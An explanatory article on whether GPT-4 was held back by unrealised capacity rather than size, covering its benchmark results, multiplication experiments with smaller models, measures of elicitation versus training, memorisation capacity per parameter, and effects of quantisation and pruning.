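# Whether large language models are held back by unused capacity: the case of GPT-4

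## GPT-4 and the argument that it was already large enough

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. It took in text and images and produced text. It outscored most human candidates on many examinations, but it also failed on questions that looked no harder than the ones it got right. One explanation is that a system that reasoned well even some of the time must already have had a network large enough for human-level intelligence, and that its failures came from how OpenAI had trained it or how people used it.

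If GPT-4 was limited by its size, improving it required a bigger network, which would take more chips and electricity to train and run. Otherwise, a network of the same size could have done much more than GPT-4 did.

### A clever and unreliable model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on more than thirty tests. On a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. GPT-4 also reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for postgraduate study, and on a semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, it answered 86.4% of questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

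The same set of results includes some very low scores. GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, was below the 5th percentile. It scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Some of its failures follow the usual pattern of doing worse on harder questions. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles from the site LeetCode and 3 of 45 hard ones. Other results reverse that pattern. GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest for American pupils up to the last year of school. On the AMC 10, the easier contest for younger pupils, it scored 30, which is the average score from guessing blindly among the five options.

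OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could make "simple reasoning errors" at odds with its competence in so many fields, invented facts, sometimes accepted obviously false statements from users, and could be confidently wrong without checking its work. GPT-4 could also take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and it did not learn from its conversations. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole series, credits OpenAI's document with setting a precedent for publishing a model's scores and weaknesses together.

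### From parameters to answers

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers representing an input into numbers representing an output. It repeatedly multiplies and adds, using other numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets the parameters, and they stay fixed during use. The straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion.

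Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Suppose the text contains the line "17 plus 25 is 42" and, for simplicity, that each word or number is one token. The model receives "17 plus 25 is" and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Say it gives 42 a probability of 0.60. Its error on this token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make 42 more likely. At a probability of 0.90 the error would be about 0.11, and at 1 it would be zero. The average of these errors over a large amount of text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A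 low loss does not guarantee good arithmetic, because sums make up a tiny part of the text and so have little effect on the average.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. Given "What is 17 plus 25?", it may well continue with "What is 18 plus 36?", since worksheets look like that. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, changes this. The model may learn to imitate good answers that people have written. It may also go through reinforcement learning, in which its own attempts are scored and training makes the better ones more likely. OpenAI used a form of this for GPT-4 in which the scores came from human preferences.

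How much post-training added to GPT-4 depended on the test. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training improved it greatly. The base model's confidence in an answer had matched its chance of being right quite closely, and post-training made that match much looser.

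Once a model is in use, its parameters are fixed, but its results can still vary. A user can ask for the answer to 17 plus 25 at once, or ask for the steps first: 7 and 5 make 12, write 2 and carry 1, then 1 and 2 and 1 make 4, so the answer is 42. Researchers call such written-out intermediate reasoning a chain of thought. A user can also take ten answers and keep the most common one, or connect the model to a calculator. These are all forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Light tuning of the parameters can also count as elicitation if it only brings out an existing ability.

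A network's capacity is what a network of its size and design could hold or compute under the best possible training. Its unrealised capacity is how much more it could do, with the best training and use, than it actually does. The argument about GPT-4 is that this difference was very large.

### What is known of GPT-4's size

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter count, its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times the size of GPT-3. Outside analysts widely use that figure, but OpenAI has never confirmed it.

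By most outside accounts, GPT-4 was also a mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks of which only a few work on any one token. If so, it used far fewer than 1.8 trillion parameters for each token. A network like this can store information in all of its parameters but computes each token with only the active ones. Its "size" could therefore mean either the total or the active count, and an argument that GPT-4 was large enough has to hold for both.

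Training compute grew faster than the parameter count between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites Epoch AI's estimates of about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Compute thus rose roughly 27 to 130 times, while parameters rose tenfold. Size alone therefore cannot explain GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3, even before considering better data and methods.

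### The argument in four premises

In its full form the argument runs as follows.

1. Some number of parameters is enough for human-level intelligence, provided that the network gets the best possible training.
2. GPT-4 had at least that many parameters.
3. GPT-4's good answers came from real reasoning, and not merely from recall or luck.
4. GPT-4's bad answers came from the way OpenAI trained it or the way people used it.

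Therefore size was not the limiting factor. "Human-level intelligence" here means the ability to do intellectual work in many subjects about as well as a capable adult.

Let N* be the smallest number of parameters that suffices for human-level performance under the best training, and let N be the number GPT-4 had. By premise 1, N* exists, and by premise 2, N ≥ N*. These premises alone imply that some setting of GPT-4's parameters would have made it human-level, whether or not anyone knew how to find that setting. Nobody knows N*, and estimates based on the human brain disagree widely, so people look to GPT-4's answers for evidence of whether it was large enough. Its good answers are some evidence that it was if it truly reasoned to produce them, and its bad answers are no evidence that it wasn't if they had causes other than size.

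The argument is most likely to fail at premise 4. Read strictly, the premise nearly assumes the conclusion, because saying that the failures came from training or use implies that they did not come from size. It needs separate support from experiments that test whether the failures go away when the training or use changes but the size stays the same.

The argument also overlooks the network's design, which is separate from its size and training history and might be at fault. *The Limitations of GPT-4*, an essay from late 2023, takes roughly this position. It argues that better engineering and data would soon close some of the gaps between GPT-4 and the human mind, but that others were more fundamental and came from the architecture and the training set-up. It therefore treats further scaling as unlikely to produce a general intelligence. Someone who holds this view can agree that size was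 not the bottleneck and still reject the optimistic part of the argument, because a network of the wrong design could fail at any size.

The blogger Sean Goedecke questions the hope that a very small model could reason well if it did not have to memorise so many facts. He suggests that reasoning may itself need many parameters. Interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic found that a small model handling questions about dogs activates a pattern for "dog", whereas a large one also has recognisable patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on broad abstractions that do not fit into a small network, then no amount of training will make a model below a certain size reason well. Goedecke offers this only as a suggestion, and it leaves open whether 1.8 trillion parameters is above that size. But it shows why premise 2 needs more evidence than the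 impression that a trillion parameters is a lot.

The conclusion is also only that extra parameters were unnecessary. A network can be large enough and still do worse than a larger one, because extra parameters can make up for poor training. If OpenAI had used the same methods to train a network ten times the size of GPT-4, the larger network might have made fewer mistakes, even if both premises about the threshold are true.

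### A strong version and a weak version

People who agree that size was not the problem may believe quite different things about GPT-4 itself.

According to the strong version of the argument, GPT-4's weights in March 2023 already contained the ability to do human-level work, and the right prompts, tools and working arrangements, perhaps with some light tuning, could have brought it out. According to the weak version, GPT-4 may not have had this ability, but a network of the same size would have had it after better training.

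The earlier addition example shows how the strong and weak versions differ. Suppose a model answers 32 when asked to add 17 and 25 immediately, but 42 when it writes out the carrying. It could already add, as we would expect if the strong version were true. Now suppose another model's training text contained no arithmetic, so it fails under any prompt. If a second network of the same size learns to add from better text, that supports only the weak version.

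If the strong version is true, so is the weak one, because an ability that is present in the weights evidently fits there. But the weak version can be true even if the strong one is false, so evidence against the strong version doesn't necessarily count against the weak one. Researchers can test the strong version by keeping the weights fixed and varying how the model is used, and the weak version by keeping the model's size fixed and varying the training. Results from long reinforcement learning on an existing base model are harder to interpret, because the training could be bringing out an old ability or building a new one, and either could raise the score.

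A week after GPT-4's release, Jack Clark (2023) made an early statement in the spirit of the strong version. Clark, who had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, wrote in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", as GPT-3 had had before it. He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and that its smartest uses would emerge over months and years as many people experimented with it. He did not say that these undiscovered abilities reached human level or argue from the number of parameters, and he attributed GPT-4's advance over earlier models to scale.

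Aschenbrenner came closer to this argument in 2024. He wrote of GPT-4's limitations that the "raw intelligence is (mostly) there", and he called removing the obstacles to using it "unhobbling". He said the models of the time had no long-term memory, could barely operate a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, and could not work independently on a problem for a week. He estimated that GPT-4 could use hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct itself over that many tokens.

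Aschenbrenner's best evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On its set of tasks for AI agents, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the post-trained model as released 20%, and a version with better post-training, tools and supporting software nearly 40%. A nearly eightfold gain from one base model is a strong sign of unrealised capacity. But post-training produced part of the gain, so it does not clearly support the strong version of the argument, and even the best version failed most of the time. Aschenbrenner also still thought that size and compute mattered. He expected effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and he wrote that an AI able to replace a remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model.

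Some contributors to internet forums were less guarded. After GPT-4 appeared, they wrote that such systems were already smart enough and that the remaining problems were engineering ones, such as short memory, the lack of continual learning and missing software for acting independently. They made these claims without estimating how many parameters intelligence needs.

People thinking about what to train next made statements closer to the weak version. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways", according to Futurism's *Bigger, Not Always Better*. His remarks fit the weak version, but they fit equally well with the fact that giant models are expensive to run. The essay *Will scaling work?*, written eight months after GPT-4's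 release, supplies a mechanism. Reinforcement learning becomes much more practical once a base model gets the right answer at least some of the time, because there is something to reward. On that reasoning, GPT-4's inconsistent successes mattered less as proof of hidden intelligence than as a starting point for more training.

None of these writers stated all four premises together. The argument is a reconstruction from views circulating in 2023 and 2024.

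### Progress since GPT-4

Later models can do far more than GPT-4 could, and a test on paid freelance work shows both how fast they have improved and how much they still can't do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

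The rate then rose quickly. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic released a later version on 9 November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision.

The rise does not settle the argument about size, because several things changed at once. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop computer with more than thirty professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work until the first had improved it. Besides these changes in how the models were used, the models were newer. The failures of October 2025 were not permanent, but the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from larger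 networks, better training or better working conditions.

Fable 5 still met the professional's standard on only 15.8% of the freelance projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. The unevenness that people noticed in GPT-4 also persists. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the freelance projects by how long they had taken a person, the models' success rate did not fall as the projects got longer. Current models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe a piece of music.

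## Five explanations of a model's failure, and the test for each

A model can fail a task for at least five reasons, and only one of them is the number of its parameters.

- Too few parameters: the network is too small for the task, however well anyone trains it.
- Poor or insufficient training: a network of this size could do the task, but training never found the right parameters. The data may have left something out, or the training method may have got stuck.
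- Lack of elicitation: the ability is in the weights, but the prompt does not bring it out.
- Too few computing steps: a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that has to answer at once may run out of steps. Every token it writes before the answer gives it another round.
- A missing faculty: the task needs something the model lacks altogether, such as a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next.

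The fourth premise of the argument about GPT-4 is that its bad answers result from how it was trained or used. Poor training, lack of elicitation and too few computing steps all fit this premise. A missing faculty usually results from the model's design, so it would count against the premise even though it has nothing to do with size.

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers change one factor and keep the others fixed:

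| Explanation | Different prompt | More post-training | Better pretraining data | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters | Little gain | Gain soon levels off | Gain soon levels off | Large gain |
| Poor training | Little gain | Large gain, if it supplies what was missing | Large gain | Some gain or none |
| Lack of elicitation | Large gain from the right wording or a few examples | Large gain from very little tuning | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
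| Too few computing steps | Gain only if the model can write out steps | Gain if the model learns to write steps or to combine them | Little gain in immediate answers | Gain from more layers |
| Missing faculty | Gain only if the prompt supplies what is missing, such as notes | None without a new component | None | None |

The last column is the least useful for diagnosis, because a larger network often does better even when poor training caused the failure. Finding a network of the same size or smaller that succeeds is more informative, since a single one shows that the task fits into that many parameters. Failures can never show as firmly that the task doesn't fit, because someone may later find a better way to train the network.

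### Multiplying long numbers

Multiplication suits these tests because researchers can make any number of problems, check the answers exactly and add difficulty one digit at a time.

GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic fell steeply as the numbers got longer. Loeber's *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* measured 95% for two numbers under 100. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured 59% for two three-digit numbers and nearly zero for two five-digit numbers. Putting solved examples in the prompt barely helped.

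Writing out the steps helped much more. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, gave GPT-4 five examples in its prompt and compared its immediate answers with those it gave after writing out its working. On four-digit numbers, written working raised accuracy from 4% to 77%. The benefit shrank as the numbers got longer, and at nine digits GPT-4 got nothing right either way.

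Dziri and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to accumulating errors. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, it gets all n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the layout that Deng and colleagues used to train smaller models, the working takes 46 tokens for four-digit numbers and 246 for nine-digit ones. If we count each token as a step, an error rate of 1% gives the model a 63% chance of getting every step right with four-digit numbers and an 8% chance with nine-digit ones. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise the nine-digit chance to 78%. A model can therefore do much better on long problems just by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows.

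Somani (2024) found that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, solved about 60% of a set of arithmetic problems on its own, and that giving it a calculator closed most of the gap in simple uses. But a calculator does the multiplication instead of the network, so it would help whichever explanation was correct.

The most informative result comes from a much smaller model. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters, about one fifteen-thousandth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Deng and colleagues trained it on 808,000 problems of each length. They compared ordinary training, on questions and answers alone, with a method that starts from written steps and gradually removes them. After either kind of training, GPT-2 Small had to answer at once:

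| Digits in each number | GPT-4, immediate answer | GPT-4, written steps | GPT-2 Small, ordinary training | GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 77% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 44% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

For 12 × 34, the training text at first contains the working, 48 + 360, between the question and the answer, 408. The digits appear in reverse order so that the model begins with the units, as people do on paper. Once the model can produce both the working and the answer, the researchers delete the first token of the working and continue training. They then delete the next token, and so on until only the question and answer are left. The model has to do internally whatever it can no longer write down. In a test on seven-digit numbers, removing eight tokens per pass through the data worked better than removing sixteen.

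Poor training can easily look like a lack of size. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Deng and other colleagues used an earlier method, training models to reproduce the internal states of a second model that wrote out its steps. On five-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small reached only 10%, while GPT-2 Medium, with twice as many layers, reached 96%. The later method raised GPT-2 Small to 95%, which shows that the model had not been too small for the task.

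Extra parameters can also make up for ordinary training. Deng and colleagues quote results for MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, whose accuracy on five-digit numbers rises from 56% with 100 million parameters to 90% with 2 billion. With better training, GPT-2 Small was more accurate than either of these models.

### Why ordinary training misses the solution

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the inner workings of networks that had and had not learned to multiply. They used a very small, two-layer transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-4. After ordinary training on four-digit multiplication, it got less than 1% of answers right. It got 100% right when the training examples first included intermediate steps, which were then gradually removed. With ordinary training, a twelve-layer network did no better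 than the two-layer one.

To see what went wrong, we can number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. For position k of the answer, the running total tₖ is the sum of all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from position k − 1. The answer's digit is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry is tₖ/10 rounded down. For 12 × 34, t₀ is 2 × 4 = 8, so we write 8. Then t₁ is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Finally, t₂ is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

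The middle digits of the answer are the hardest. With four-digit factors, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products and on a carry that six more products can affect. In ordinary training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leading one, later learned the third from the right, and never learned the four in between. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. Training improves the parameters by small adjustments, and no small adjustment led from this partial solution to the full one.

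Bai and colleagues then added a second training target, which required the network to also predict the running total tₖ at each position of the answer. With this target, the two-layer network reached 99% without seeing written steps. The comparison is well controlled because they kept the network's size fixed and changed only the training signal. However, the extra target works only for multiplication, and someone who already knew the method had to design it.

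None of this shows that the networks learned multiplication as a general rule. A child who has learned long multiplication on short numbers can apply it to longer ones, if slowly, but Deng and colleagues trained and tested GPT-2 Small on numbers of the same length. Dziri and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication pairs and found nearly perfect accuracy on the sizes in the training data, followed by a sharp drop on larger ones. Neither training on written steps nor a much longer training run, which cost $50,000, prevented the drop. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers mostly match patterns from their training.

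The network's design may explain this failure. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The network had 321 parameters and trained on numbers of two to six binary digits. By applying its rule repeatedly, it then correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 binary digits long. Small transformers learned the single update perfectly from the same grid, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei made the task much easier by computing the products in advance and training the network on the correct next state of the grid. Still, the result is good evidence that design can matter more than the number of parameters.

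### Which explanations survive

The size explanation fails for multiplication up to nine digits. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters, less than a hundredth of one per cent of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion. GPT-2 Small used its whole network for multiplication, while GPT-4 also had to store everything else it had learned. Even if GPT-4 used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, a multiplier the size of GPT-2 Small would have taken up less than a tenth of one per cent of that tenth.

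A missing faculty was not the cause either, since GPT-2 Small managed without a calculator or notes. Lack of elicitation and too few computing steps both explain part of GPT-4's trouble, because the same weights did far better with written working. That result doesn't show how much each contributed, since asking for written working both prompts the model to use a procedure and gives it more computation. The number of computing steps also limited GPT-2 Small. On eleven-digit numbers it could not do all of the working internally, but it got more than 70% right when it could write out part of it.

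The training explanation has the best support. Changing only the training raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on five-digit numbers from 1% to 95%. For this one task, that result confirms the weak version of the argument, that a network of GPT-4's size could have done more after better training. The gains at four and five digits only partly support the strong version, that the ability was already in GPT-4's weights.

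Later models have largely overcome the failure. In an interview with the University of Waterloo, Deng said that GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit multiplication and that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. The informal test *LLM Mental Math* goes up to the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model solved that problem in May 2025, but in June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every problem right. We can't tell from these scores what caused the failure, because the newer models differ in training, in how much they reason before answering, and perhaps in size. Bai and colleagues also point out that some commercial models may use tools for multiplication.

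### Limits of the tests

The factors interact, although the table of predictions treats them as separate. Post-training that teaches a model to write out its working also gives it more computing steps. A larger network may gain far more from a training method than a smaller one, as GPT-2 Medium did on five-digit numbers when it learned from another model's internal states. Tests that change one factor at a time can miss these interactions.

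Multiplication is also an unusually favourable task, because it has a short, exact procedure and a computer can generate unlimited training problems with correct working. If 321 parameters are enough for it in the right design, GPT-4's difficulty with it is weak evidence of how many parameters general intelligence needs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, GPT-2 Small scored only 41% when it wrote out the steps and just 30% after training that gradually removed them. GPT-4 scored 91% with steps and 44% without. Size may account for some of the gap between the two models, although GPT-4 also had far more training.

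### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Elicitation gradually becomes training as tuning increases. A prompt with five examples does not change the model's weights, while fine-tuning can change a few parameters or all of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. The distinction matters because the strong version of the argument allows light tuning but not teaching the model new abilities.

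One way to draw a line is to measure how much information the intervention supplies. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. A correct answer costs 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gave it a quarter, and so on. Let ℓᵢ be the cost of training example i just before the model learns from it, and L the finished model's average cost on new examples. The excess description length is then

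EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose encoding four training examples takes 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new example. The model has learned 12 − 4 = 8 bits that help it with new examples. If the training answers are random, the measure stays close to zero however long training lasts, because nothing in them helps with new examples.

When a model already has an ability, a few examples should be enough to show it which ability to use, and each further example adds less. When it lacks the ability, the information it absorbs per example can rise for a while as it assembles the parts of the skill. When Donoway and colleagues taught models a skill such as multiplication beforehand, learning the target task took roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* reports the same pattern across several model families and kinds of task, and a single example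 was sometimes enough to elicit the ability.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so such figures are upper limits. The researchers also found no principled point at which an adaptation stops being superficial.

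Any line between eliciting an ability and teaching it is therefore a convention, but a ratio is more useful than a fixed number of bits. We can say that an intervention elicits an ability if it supplies less than about a hundredth of the information that a similar model without the ability would need to reach the same score. If it supplies more than about a tenth, it teaches the ability, and anything in between is a mixture. By this standard, the five worked examples in GPT-4's prompt were probably elicitation. A digit carries at most 3.3 bits, so five four-digit examples in the layout used for GPT-2 Small would hold about 1,000 bits. GPT-2 Small's training with the working was teaching, since training on hundreds of thousands of problems without it had left the model at 1% on five-digit numbers.

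The comparison with a model that lacks the ability is necessary because some skills take little information to specify. At 32 bits per parameter, Wei's whole multiplication network takes up about 10,000 bits, so even a small file could teach multiplication from scratch. The ratio is also hard to measure, because the amount of information a model absorbs depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues worked out their measure for learning from given answers and left reinforcement learning for later. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong score supplies at most one bit per attempt, but a long training run can include millions of attempts, so the total could be either too little to teach a skill or enough to do so.

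## What a network of a given size can store and compute

GPT-2 Small's success at multiplication shows that one skill fits into 117 million parameters. How much fits into 1.8 trillion depends on both how much information a network can store in its parameters and how many steps of calculation it can carry out before producing a token. Extra parameters always add storage, but they add steps only if they form extra layers, the successive stages through which the network passes each token.

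### Bits per parameter

To measure how much a model stores, researchers need text whose information content they know exactly. Ordinary text is unsuitable because a model that correctly completes "17 plus 25 is" may have memorised the line or learned to add. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers on random strings. One random string doesn't help predict another, so a model can beat chance only by storing the strings.

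Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. Before training, a model needs all 704 bits to encode a string. Suppose that after training it gives every correct token a probability of one half. Each token then costs 1 bit, the string costs 64 bits, and the model must have stored the other 640. For n strings, the amount stored is

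704n − (the total cost of the n strings under the trained model).

When there are few strings, the model stores them all, so the total stored grows with the number of strings. Beyond a certain point, the total stops growing. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough to store some 36,000 complete strings. Most networks with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters stored between 3 and 4 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues settled on an estimate of about 3.6. This is a lower bound, because training may have missed parameter settings that store more.

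Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead measured how much factual information networks can store. They generated biographies of imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. A birth date chosen from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years contains log₂ 67,200 bits, or about 16. A university chosen from a list of 300 contains about 8.2 bits. Together, all the attributes contain 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures to each fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

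The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their networks also had to learn the sentences around them and link each attribute to the right name. They also checked that the facts were usable by lightly tuning the networks on questions about half of the people, after which the networks could answer questions about the other half. Morris and colleagues counted anything that allowed a string to be encoded in fewer bits, whether or not the model could have answered a question about it. Their networks also saw the same data far more often, since a million training steps with 2,048 strings each would show a set of 36,000 strings more than 50,000 times. This repetition may matter less than the difference in counting, because Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that going beyond 1,000 exposures would add much.

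### The sum for GPT-4

At 3.6 bits each, 1.8 trillion parameters could store about 6.5 trillion bits, or 0.8 terabytes. According to an unconfirmed figure that circulated widely in 2023, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens of text, some of them repeats. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so that figure is consistent with the outside estimates of training compute if GPT-4 had between 100 and 500 billion active parameters.

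As plain text, 13 trillion tokens take up roughly 50 terabytes, but much of that is predictable. Suppose a good model's pretraining loss is 2.1, or 3 bits per token. The unpredictable part of the text is then 39 trillion bits, or about 5 terabytes, which is six times what GPT-4 could have stored. Repeated text would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. GPT-4 therefore could not have kept all its training text word for word, and had to rely on patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues found that small networks trained on real text memorised passages until their storage was full, and only then began to predict new text better.

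Facts take much less room to store than the text that states them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a network of 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits each. At the same rate, GPT-4 could hold more than 250 times as much. A lack of storage therefore probably doesn't cause its mistakes about well-documented facts, although larger models do recall more of the rare ones.

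The 0.8 terabytes may be too high for GPT-4. Morris and colleagues measured networks at most one ninety-thousandth of its reported size, and all were dense, meaning that every parameter works on every token. GPT-4 was probably a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, but such networks still store information in nearly all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li built one with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, and it stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than a dense network. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports a similar result for memorising phone books, where networks that used only 2 of their 64 experts for each token matched dense networks of the same total size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that, among published mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicts knowledge of obscure facts better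 than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

Real training text also repeats most facts far fewer than 1,000 times. These corrections bring the estimate down considerably:

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Total for 1.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, dense network | 3.6 | 0.81 terabytes |
| Facts met 1,000 times, dense network | 2 | 0.45 terabytes |
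| Facts met 1,000 times, mixture of experts | about 1.5 | 0.35 terabytes |
| Facts met 100 times, mixture of experts | about 0.7 | 0.15 terabytes |

How much useful knowledge a network stores depends heavily on its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about people who rarely reappeared. When the networks saw each useful fact 100 times, they stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the added text. Putting a special token in front of each useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. The token thus increased the useful knowledge stored tenfold without adding parameters, which is the kind of gain that the weak version of the argument predicts.

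### Removing parts of a trained network

Each parameter usually takes 16 bits of memory, several times more than the 3.6 bits it can store. The remaining bits could be idle or could help with calculation. In Morris and colleagues' networks, doubling the precision to 32 bits raised storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. If much of a trained network is idle, researchers should be able to remove some of it without harm. They have tried rounding the parameters to fewer bits (quantisation), setting individual parameters to zero (pruning) and deleting whole layers.

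Networks can tolerate some rounding of their parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks lost nothing at 8 bits per parameter, even when they were full, but at 4 bits their storage fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Ordinary language models lose less at 4 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the average score of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters fell only from 48.7 to 47.4, while rounding to 3 bits did serious damage. A network filled with random facts probably has less spare capacity than one trained on ordinary text, although the rounding methods also differed.

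Below 4 bits, how much performance a model loses depends strongly on the task. *ThinkBit* (2026) describes a method that compressed Qwen3-1.7B to about 2.5 bits per parameter. The model's average over seven tests fell from 58.9 to 51.1, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 91.2 to 46.7. Larger models in the same family lost much less, scoring 86.6 on MATH-500 after compression at 8 billion parameters and 92.7 at 14 billion. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that quantization harms small models more, and that going from 4 bits to 3 hurts reasoning more than general tasks. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 combinations of model, method and precision and concluded that the number of bits alone does not determine the damage.

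Pruning individual parameters can also keep a model from giving an answer it has already found. The models in *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) often reached the right answer in their reasoning but then looped until they ran out of tokens. Anyone who looked only at final scores would conclude that the pruned models could no longer solve the problems.

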